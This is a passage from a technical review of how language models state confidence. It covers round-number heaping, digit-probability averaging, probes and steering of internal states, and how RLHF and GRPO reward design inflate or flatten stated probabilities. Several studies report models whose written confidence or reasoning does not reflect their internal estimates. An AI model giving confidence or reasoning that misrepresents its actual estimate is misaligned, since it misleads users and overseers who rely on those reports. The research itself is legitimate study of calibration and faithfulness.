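Heaping explains some of this, because nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or above, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats. But rounding alone would weaken a positive correlation without reversing it, and the weak link between labels and choices doesn't involve the number scale. At least in these small models, a preference for round numbers doesn't fully explain the instability.

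### Does training text explain the round numbers?

Dai and Wang attribute the rounding to how often different numbers appear in training text. In two open models, they examined the five most likely tokens at the point where the model writes its confidence. On a 0–100 scale, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%. Across conditions, these shares correlated with the shares of multiples of five in the models' replies (0.93 and 0.91).

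This is weak evidence about the cause. The software chooses each reply from these probabilities, so the two shares would rise and fall together whatever caused the preference. The finding shows that the rounding is already present in the token probabilities before the software chooses a reply, but doesn't explain what caused it.

A useful control is to ask for a number when there is nothing to estimate. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models for random numbers and treated any departure from equal probabilities as number preference. They then reduced the probability of the preferred numbers when the same models rated texts. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of the number *y*, *U*(*y*) its probability under an even spread and *R*(*y*) its probability in the random task, the corrected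 probability is proportional to

$$p(y)\left(\frac{U(y)}{R(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model asked for a random choice among 85, 90 and 95 gives 90 a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. At full strength (λ = 1), the correction makes 85 the likeliest number in case A and 95 in case B, each with a probability of 0.57. The two cases no longer produce the same printed number.

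In one of the study's tasks, five models rated how similar two sentences were. The correction raised their average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.72 when the random-number prompt included the task's instructions. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four models gained between 0.002 and 0.06. The correction did little to improve ratings of how helpful a chatbot's replies were. So a model's preference for certain numbers can distort its ratings, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and the study did not test stated confidence.

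There is some evidence that models pick up the number frequencies of their training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that digits in a 22-terabyte public training collection follow Benford's law, under which a number's first digit is *d* with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Open models similarly favoured small digits. But this bias would favour numbers that begin with 1 over 90 and 95, which is the opposite of the pattern in stated confidence. An explanation based on frequency therefore has to depend on context, such as how often each number follows words like "confidence" or "sure".

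Text frequency is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Sato and colleagues compared four models before and after alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give replies people prefer. Both versions of each model had learned from the same original text. When rating English-to-German translations from 0 to 9, the aligned versions mostly gave scores around 8, while the earlier versions spread their scores more widely. Kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a distribution peaks, rose from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.41 to 53 for Mistral.

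The comparison may exaggerate the change. Each score was the average of up to ten replies, so an earlier version's scores could look smooth even if its individual replies clustered on a few numbers. The earlier versions were also poor at following the instructions. Alignment does not always produce this heaping, since the aligned versions' scores did not pile up on one number for translations from Nepali or Sinhala.

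Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked in the training text for the source of a model's stated confidence. For each question, they retrieved ten training examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply. They then estimated how strongly each example influenced the stated confidence by comparing how training on the example and training on the reply would each change the model.

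In OLMo2-13B, the examples about confidence usually had more influence than those about the subject. The subject examples had more influence in only 0.78 comparisons for every one in which they had less. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, that ratio was 1.42, so the subject examples usually had more influence. These results suggest that some models partly imitate the way people talk about confidence. They don't show why models write 95 rather than 93, and Xia and colleagues note that such influence scores sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly.

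A direct test would change the training text and train the model again. Researchers could start with an open text collection and make two edited versions:

- **Confidence edits:** replace round numbers with nearby ones wherever a passage states a confidence, so that 90 becomes each number from 88 to 92 equally often.
- **Other edits:** make the same number of replacements in prices, distances and other figures that have nothing to do with confidence.

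Researchers would train one copy of the model on each edited version of the text and one on the original. If models learn round numbers from statements of confidence, editing those statements should reduce rounding much more than the other edits do. If the overall frequency of round numbers matters, both kinds of edit should reduce rounding. If neither does, the cause more likely lies in later training or in the model's internal estimate.

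Another copy could learn from text in which an arbitrary number, such as 87, often follows words about confidence. If that copy began to favour 87, this would be strong evidence that a number can become a focal answer by appearing often in such contexts. Testing every copy before and after alignment would show whether alignment brings the round numbers back.

### Averaging over the digits

Whatever causes the rounding, anyone who can see the token probabilities can recover some of the detail that the printed number leaves out. Merdjanovska and colleagues do this for models that write two-digit confidence numbers one digit at a time:

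$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

In case A above, the tens digit is 8 with probability 0.44 and 9 with probability 0.56, so the weighted average of 80 and 90 is 85.6. After the model writes 9, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.10/0.56, or about 0.18, which adds 0.9 for a total of 86.5. The same calculation for case B gives 91.4, so the method separates two replies that both appear as 90.

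The true averages were 88.3 and 91.7. The error occurs because the formula uses only the units digits that could follow the 9 the model wrote. If the model had begun with 8 in case A, the next digit would certainly have been 5. An exact average requires another run for each possible tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the shortcut because the tens digit matters most. The formula also cannot include 100, because it has three digits.

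On each of four classification tasks, Qwen3-32B printed at most 12 distinct confidence values. Averaging raised this to between 630 and 2,227 per task. The extra thresholds are useful. On the film reviews, for example, they reduced the share of answers that had to be rejected to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%.

But the added detail does little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so about nine more in every thousand pairs of right and wrong answers were in the correct order. Calibration error hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234). The area under the accuracy–rejection curve rose more, from 0.713 to 0.736, but having more thresholds can also raise this measure.

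Merdjanovska and colleagues tried another method, asking for the two most likely labels, each with its own confidence. This gave a better AUROC of 0.689 and lowered calibration error to 0.202, but the numbers were not much finer, as the five most common values still covered 93% of replies. Such rankings need some caution, since Kim and Kang show that which confidence measure looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

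Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average over every candidate probability in a forecast and use the candidates' spread to measure uncertainty. On 72 test events, their system had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. The system also supplied recent news and trends and adjusted its forecasts using past outcomes, so the result doesn't show how much the averaging helped.

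### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

A user without access to token probabilities can still ask for less rounded numbers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested such an instruction on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about future events.

The instruction didn't improve the forecasts. In the main analysis, the Brier score was 0.011 worse than with a plain prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested (adjusted *p* = 0.77). The study doesn't report whether the forecasts became less round, so the models may have ignored the instruction.

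Even if they had followed it perfectly, any improvement would have been hard to see. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves a forecast by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the expected Brier score if the original estimate was sound. Rounding to the nearest ten adds at most 0.0025, about half the standard error of the study's estimate.

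## What a model has computed before it states a number

A stated confidence of 90 leaves out information only if the model has computed a more precise estimate. The digit probabilities suggest that it may have, but averaging over them barely improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have also examined the earlier internal states that open models produce as they read and answer a question.

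A model has a separate state for each token of the text, and each layer updates these states. Attention lets the state at one token draw on the states at earlier tokens, but not later ones. The state at the end of an answer therefore can't depend on a request for confidence that comes afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues used this fact to find out when a model works out its confidence.

### When confidence forms

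The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. After it answered trivia questions, they put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break, over a hundred tokens of instructions and a final colon. The model then wrote a confidence class such as "Almost certain". If it worked out its confidence only on request, it would have to do so at the final colon, but if it did so automatically, the line break after the answer might already hold the result.

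Steering is one way to test whether a model has computed its confidence before it states a number. Researchers find a direction in the space of internal states that separates high-confidence replies from low-confidence ones, then push the state along that direction while the model runs. Pushing at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Pushing at the final colon also changed it, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. The same push had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the answer.

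Patching tests whether the state at one position is enough to restore a lost reply. Kumaran and colleagues took answers with high stated confidence and overwrote their tokens with averages from 100 other cases, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest class. They then put back the original state at a single position and layer. Doing this at the line break restored part of the confidence, with the best recovery at layer 25. Doing it at the final colon restored nearly all of the confidence, but only after layer 30, as expected, because the model computes its reply directly from that state. In the reverse test, they left the answer alone and replaced one state with an average over high- and low-confidence cases, which partly disrupted the reply at either position.

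These results could also mean that the line break only stores what the answer was. To check, the researchers moved the model's state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence case lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence case, and the opposite swap raised it, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. These shifts were larger than those from swapping states between two cases of equal confidence.

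The researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the peak in layers 30 to 36. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22 to 28. The information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon.

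This is probably not the only route, since nearly four fifths of the replies stayed the same when it was blocked. With the longer prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information passed through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call the route dominant rather than exclusive. They found that the line break played a similar role with a 0–100 scale, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most of their tests on Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

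### What the early signal contains

Researchers often study what a state contains by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts something of interest from the state's values. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while a probe of its state at the line break explained 38%. In another analysis in the same paper, the line-break figure was about 75%, so the exact figure depends on the method. In either case, the state contains much information about the coming reply that the token probabilities don't.

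The extra information doesn't make the stated confidence more accurate. Stated confidence picked out correct answers with an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.75 for the average token probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the model's state just before the answer, which contains more information than either measure of confidence but little about whether the answer is right. That state explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities, but a probe on it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

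Some evidence suggests that a focal answer can hide such variation. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on difficult multiple-choice questions, and the model gave its confidence as 100 in more than 98% of its replies. When it chose from ten verbal labels instead, its choices helped predict which answers it would later withhold.

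*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions for which stated confidence predicted it at close to chance. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the information exists inside the model but isn't reflected in the number it writes.

### How the number becomes too high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly a model favored high numbers, the researchers subtracted the average logit of six low numbers (0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) from that of six high ones (70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99). Neither group includes 50, so the results concern inflated confidence rather than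 middling replies.

The researchers replaced wrong answers with the correct ones before asking the model for its confidence. They selected the cases where this weakened the pull toward high numbers, and traced which connections inside the model accounted for the change. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the pull.

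A control experiment on Qwen2.5-3B suggests why a correct answer lowers confidence. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". The table shows the four kinds of replacement and the change in the pull toward high numbers for each, averaged over many questions.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
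| Another form of the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A wrong answer lowered confidence about as much as the right one. Confidence fell because the model's own answer was gone, so these connections seem to raise confidence in whatever the model said, true or not. But they aren't the only source of stated confidence. When the researchers traced the cases in which the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different.

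Weakening the ten components that mattered most for overconfidence made the written numbers better calibrated. On questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. On MMLU it fell less, from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama. In a larger Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the ECE on the questions about people, places and works fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

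Better calibration did not always make the numbers more useful. Strengthening the correction for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score also depends on how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger correction probably weakened that separation. A standard recalibration of Llama's written numbers, with no change inside the model, reached an ECE of 0.008.

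### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes a stronger claim for hidden knowledge. Miao and Ungar studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they measured how often a model was right in 50 attempts, then fitted a probe to predict this accuracy from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

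Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the accuracy and stated-confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information for a good estimate but doesn't use it when writing the number.

Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence that two probes measure different things than they may seem. Suppose a model's internal state consisted of just two values and each probe read one of them. The directions would be perpendicular, but if the two values always rose and fell together from question to question, the probes' readings would too. The angle alone doesn't determine how closely the readings agree across questions, which is what matters here.

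The relationship also changed with the prompt. This time Miao and Ungar found the confidence direction by subtracting the average low-confidence state from the average high-confidence state, and they found the accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its chances, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it also had to solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, though in a different layer. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the states from the end of the prompt, so written reasoning could not have caused the shift, though preparing to solve the problem might have.

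They then showed that the confidence direction controls what the model writes. Pushing Mistral 7B's state one way or the other along it varied the average stated confidence on mathematics problems between 23 and 99. To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and pushed the state just far enough to reach it. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. A written number can therefore follow a better estimate when an intervention connects the two. These figures use the average of 50 stated numbers per question, so they don't show whether any single reply became less round.

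### Confidence as commitment

Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a fictitious user or to say "I don't know". Kumaran hadn't told the models about this choice when they rated their confidence. The eight included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, so the results are not limited to small models.

Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, it also predicted correctness better than the two kinds of stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

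A simple decision rule could produce the same gap. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly but correctness only in part, since some answers rated at 80% would be wrong. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. For the verbal labels, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

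This rules out the idea that stated confidence is just a noisy version of the evidence in the token probabilities, but not the possibility that the model holds a mistaken belief. A model that sincerely overestimated some of its answers would rate them highly and stand by them, and neither the rating nor the choice would be good evidence that the answers were correct. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still be a kind of confidence, and describes stated confidence as organised more around commitment than correctness.

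Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Using the model's state just after its answer, before it had seen the later choice, one probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. Using the state at the end of the question, they scored 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the signal about the choice therefore appeared once the model had answered, near where Kumaran and colleagues had found confidence forming in Gemma 3. Pushing the state along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

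The probe's readings for the later choice fell into two distinct clusters. The smaller contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model withheld its answer. If stated confidence draws on such a signal, some of its coarseness may already be in the internal estimate, and a focal answer may hide less detail than the rounding explanation suggests. But Kumaran fitted the probe to separate two choices, which makes two clusters more likely, and the same state could contain a finer signal that this probe did not detect.

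### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before the final answer, which gives them more chances to detect uncertainty. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested whether the stated confidence reflects that uncertainty. They fitted a probe to the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer in two open models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and compared its estimates with the stated confidence on four sets of factual questions. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower. On questions about lesser-known people and things, for example, Qwen's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529, while the probe's was 0.014.

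In one case, Qwen was asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. It wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't "100% sure", then answered York with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 0.665, which is lower than 0.85 but still too high for a wrong answer.

The probe was much better at predicting which questions the model could answer than which of its answers were right. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

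A model's confidence may also be largely fixed before it writes any reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained to forecast events. When they forced a model to answer without reasoning, its answer and confidence were largely the same as after a full chain of thought. They also removed influential news articles from the prompts. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. The size of the change in the forecast correlated at 0.57 with the change in a probe's reading, but at only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning.

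Models can express doubt in words as well as numbers. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounded with three estimates of its internal confidence, based respectively on internal states, token probabilities and how often the model repeated a step when it wrote it again. Training Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning examples lowered its decisiveness on graduate-level questions from 0.80 to 0.46, but its confidence, as estimated from internal states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89.

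This resembles hedging, but in words rather than stated probabilities. How faithful a model appears also depends on which internal estimate one trusts. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated steps. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single internal uncertainty that words could express faithfully.

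A model may be unable to describe its uncertainty even when its own answers make that uncertainty plain. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 20 models to summarise all the answers they might give to a question and how likely each was. The summaries, including those from reasoning models, generally matched the real spread of answers no better than a single most likely answer did. Qwen2.5 72B, when it reasoned step by step, offered alternatives on 36% of the questions even though its repeated answers all agreed. Summaries improved when a model first saw 10 or 20 of its own answers. A model's repeated answers therefore contain some information about its uncertainty that a single request for a number may not retrieve.

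### What a probe can and cannot establish

A well-calibrated probe shows what a researcher can work out from a model's internal state, which may be more than the model itself uses. A botanist can similarly estimate a tree's age from its rings, though the tree has no belief about its age. Good calibration therefore doesn't establish that the probe reveals the model's true belief or that the written number distorts it.

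Probes also have an advantage over stated confidence. Xi and colleagues fitted theirs with 10,000 questions whose answers they had already marked right or wrong, and much of its calibration may come from those marks. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. On the questions about lesser-known people and things, Qwen's probe scored 0.913 and its stated confidence 0.812, a much smaller difference than the one in calibration.

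A probe may succeed just by recognising difficult questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simpler predictors such as answer length, the model's token probabilities and question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, internal states added little once the comparison included difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

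A probe can also measure different things in different situations. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe for correctness on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and kept it fixed as the user replied. The probe's reading then moved with the answer the model kept. A probe fitted to correctness may therefore partly measure the model's commitment to an answer, an ambiguity that also affects stated confidence.

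Intervening on a model's internal state gives better evidence than a probe alone of whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Kumaran and colleagues could read information about confidence at several positions in Gemma 3 where changing the state had no effect on the reply. When researchers derive a direction from high and low stated confidence, a successful intervention along it shows what controls the stated confidence, but not that the state represents a probability of being right.

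Most of these interventions used open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of the leading closed models, so it is unclear whether the same mechanisms produce the round and middling numbers those models state.

A proposed test of whether models default to certain numbers would compare answers given with the same stated confidence. Researchers would train a probe to predict correctness on one set of questions, then apply it to new answers for which the model wrote 90. Probe readings between 0.88 and 0.92 would be consistent with rounding. Readings from 0.4 to 0.99, with the higher ones more often right, would suggest that the model defaults to 90 even when the probe can detect useful differences between its answers. Comparing answers to the same question would guard against a probe that only detects how hard the question is.

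Researchers could then swap the internal states behind a high and a low probe reading. If the model uses the difference, the probabilities it assigns to 85 and 95 should shift, even if the written number remains 90. If they don't shift, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use when it states its confidence.

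## How training pushes numbers toward the top or the middle

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a scoring method gives each one a reward, and an update makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. The reward depends on what the model writes, so training can move the confidence it states away from its internal estimate.

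Researchers have blamed this later training for two opposite faults: too much confidence in answers, and forecasts that stay too close to 50%.

### Rewards that leave out doubt

In mathematics and programming, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model earns as much for answering "3" with 50% confidence as with 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an event that has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster gives it 60% and another 100%. Both predict that it will happen, so both are right 60% of the time and earn the same average reward for accuracy. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, gives the first forecaster an average penalty of 0.24 and the second 0.40.

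A reward for accuracy doesn't encourage a model to report doubt or to exaggerate its confidence. Training pushes stated confidence upward only if confident replies earn a higher reward, which can happen when the reward is based on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward.

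In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of models from 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version trained on written instructions expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. The researchers then used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

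The human choices used to train that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters seem to have disliked doubt without especially liking certainty. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, though, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so readers don't treat a plain answer as neutral.

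These results concern words, and the study didn't test whether raters prefer "90%" to "60%". A simple calculation shows what such a preference could do. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score plus a bonus of *b* times the stated confidence *r*. For a model whose true belief is *q*, the part of the expected reward that depends on *r* is

$$-(r-q)^2 + b\,r$$

This is highest at *r* = *q* + *b*/2. If *b* is 0.2, the model does best by adding 10 percentage points to every belief, up to a maximum of 100%, so 70% becomes 80% and anything from 90% up becomes 100%. Even a mild preference for confidence could therefore create a pile of replies at 100%, but it wouldn't explain piles at 90% or 95%.

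In newer studies, training doesn't always push confidence upward, and the direction seems to depend on the task and the kind of training. Sato and colleagues found that alignment made ratings cluster for only some languages, and Gani and colleagues found that training on long reasoning examples made a model's wording less decisive.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also make the reward depend on how accurate the stated confidence is. The Brier score serves this purpose, since its expected penalty, *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)², is lowest when *r* equals *q*. Used alone, however, this reward has a loophole. A model that chooses both the answer and the number could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Adding one point for a right answer closes the loophole, because the expected reward becomes

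$$q - \left[q(1-q) + (r-q)^2\right] = q^2 - (r-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the model still does best by reporting its true belief. The reward for doing so is *q*², which rises with the chance of being right, so the model should also give the answer it thinks most likely. Forecasting has no such loophole because the question already specifies the event to predict.

Even a sound scoring rule can produce extreme numbers if the training method rescales the rewards. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The reward was the negative Brier score. One variant used a standard method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which the model writes several forecasts for the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average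 reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Another variant left out the division.

The standard variant put 39.3% of its forecasts within ten points of 0% or 100%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. In one reply, the model wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The variant without the division put only 7.9% of its forecasts in those ranges.

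The division can cause this. In an invented example, an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| Forecast and reward | Event happens (90% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, plain reward | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 100%, plain reward | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 90%, after GRPO's rescaling | −1 | +1 | −0.8 |
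| 100%, after GRPO's rescaling | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The plain reward favours 90%, as it should. With two forecasts, the rescaling always turns the better reward into +1 and the worse into −1, whatever the gap between them. The 100% forecast wins narrowly nine times out of ten and loses heavily once, but after rescaling each narrow win counts as much as the heavy loss, so training pushes the model toward 100%. Turtel and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that the division hides the large penalties for rare mistakes.

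Some events really are almost certain, so a low share of extreme forecasts isn't good in itself. The variant without the division also produced faulty replies, such as gibberish and sudden switches into Chinese. With 100,000 more training questions and added penalties for such replies, the share of extreme forecasts was 13.1%. On the larger training set, the method without the division lowered the ECE from 0.089 before any of this training to 0.054. The Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.192, but Polymarket's prices had a better score of 0.151.

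### Does calibration training remove heaping?

A model that writes only 20, 50 and 80 can be perfectly calibrated, so training can improve calibration without making the numbers finer. To find out whether training removes heaping, a researcher has to count how often the model writes each number.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state the probability that its answer was wrong. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and converted that spread into a probability of error using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. They then rewarded the model for writing a number close to this probability. The model couldn't exploit the Brier score's loophole because its answers were already fixed.

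On factual questions, the new method cut ECE from 42.0% to 7.2%, while training with a plain Brier reward cut it to 15.7%. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training set, ECE was 32.2% with no extra training, 33.3% with the Brier reward and 3.2% with the new method. Both kinds of training also made the stated confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82 with the new method and to 0.83 with the Brier reward.

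The rescaling that affected the Polymarket forecasts may also explain why the Brier reward did worse here. Jenane and colleagues also used GRPO, and each group of replies concerned a single answer that was either right or wrong, so the highest reward always went to the number closest to 1 if the answer was right, or closest to 0 if it was wrong. With a target of 0.3, the highest reward would go to the number closest to 0.3. They didn't test this explanation.

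The study doesn't report how often the trained model wrote each number, but its reward gives the model no reason to avoid round ones. The reward is 1 minus the gap between the written number and the target, with any gap below 0.05 counted as 0.05. Every target lies within 0.05 of a multiple of 0.1, so a model could earn the maximum reward on every question by writing only the eleven multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1. This kind of training can spread replies along the scale and still leave them clustered on round numbers.

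Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, report the spread of replies, though mainly for confidence expressed in words. They had each model answer every training question ten times. They added one of nine phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", to each answer depending on how well it agreed with the others, and trained the model on the results. For comparison, they trained a version with an added component that predicts the agreement directly as a number, without writing digits. The table shows both versions of OLMo2 13B on 932 factual questions.

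| Agreement | Matching phrase | Share of written replies | Share of numerical predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.1 | Impossible | 33.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1–0.2 | Almost impossible | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| 0.2–0.3 | Unlikely | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.3–0.4 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% | 21.8% |
| 0.4–0.55 | Possible | 7.2% | 23.7% |
| 0.55–0.7 | Likely | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | Quite likely | 3.0% | 0.6% |
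| 0.8–0.9 | Very likely | 7.5% | 0% |
| 0.9–1 | Certain | 1.8% | 0% |

Before this training, the model tended to answer without expressing doubt. Afterwards, its replies were heaped on the doubtful side of the scale, where three phrases made up 70% of them. Doubt was appropriate, since the model got only about 22% of these questions right, but it used the doubtful phrases unevenly. "Unlikely" was rare, while the phrases on either side of it were common. The numerical predictions show no such dip, which suggests that phrases can become focal answers just as numbers can.

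The numerical version also never predicted an agreement above 0.8, although no rater had rewarded it for caution. It had learned to minimise squared error, so its best prediction for cases it couldn't tell apart was their average. If some answers have an agreement of 1 and others 0.5, and the model can't tell which are which, it should predict something in between. The numerical predictions matched the actual agreement slightly better than the phrases did, with a score of 0.81 against 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Limited information can therefore move numbers toward the middle, so a cautious forecast may not be hedged.

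### Forecasts that stop short

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news and forecast the same event separately. Another copy tries to resolve their disagreements, and a formula then moves the combined forecast away from 50%. The team added the formula because, in its experience, models often give a probability of about 60% when the true one is something like 85%, and changing the prompt did little to correct this.

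The report calls RLHF the likely cause but doesn't compare a model before and after that training. Zhou and colleagues found RLHF associated with a shift in the opposite direction, toward certainty. Both could be right, since raters may dislike "I'm not sure" in an answer about a capital city and still reward caution about next month's news. A direct test, proposed here, would be to ask one model the same forecasting questions before and after RLHF. If RLHF is the cause, events given a 60% chance should happen about 60% of the time before the training and clearly more often after it.

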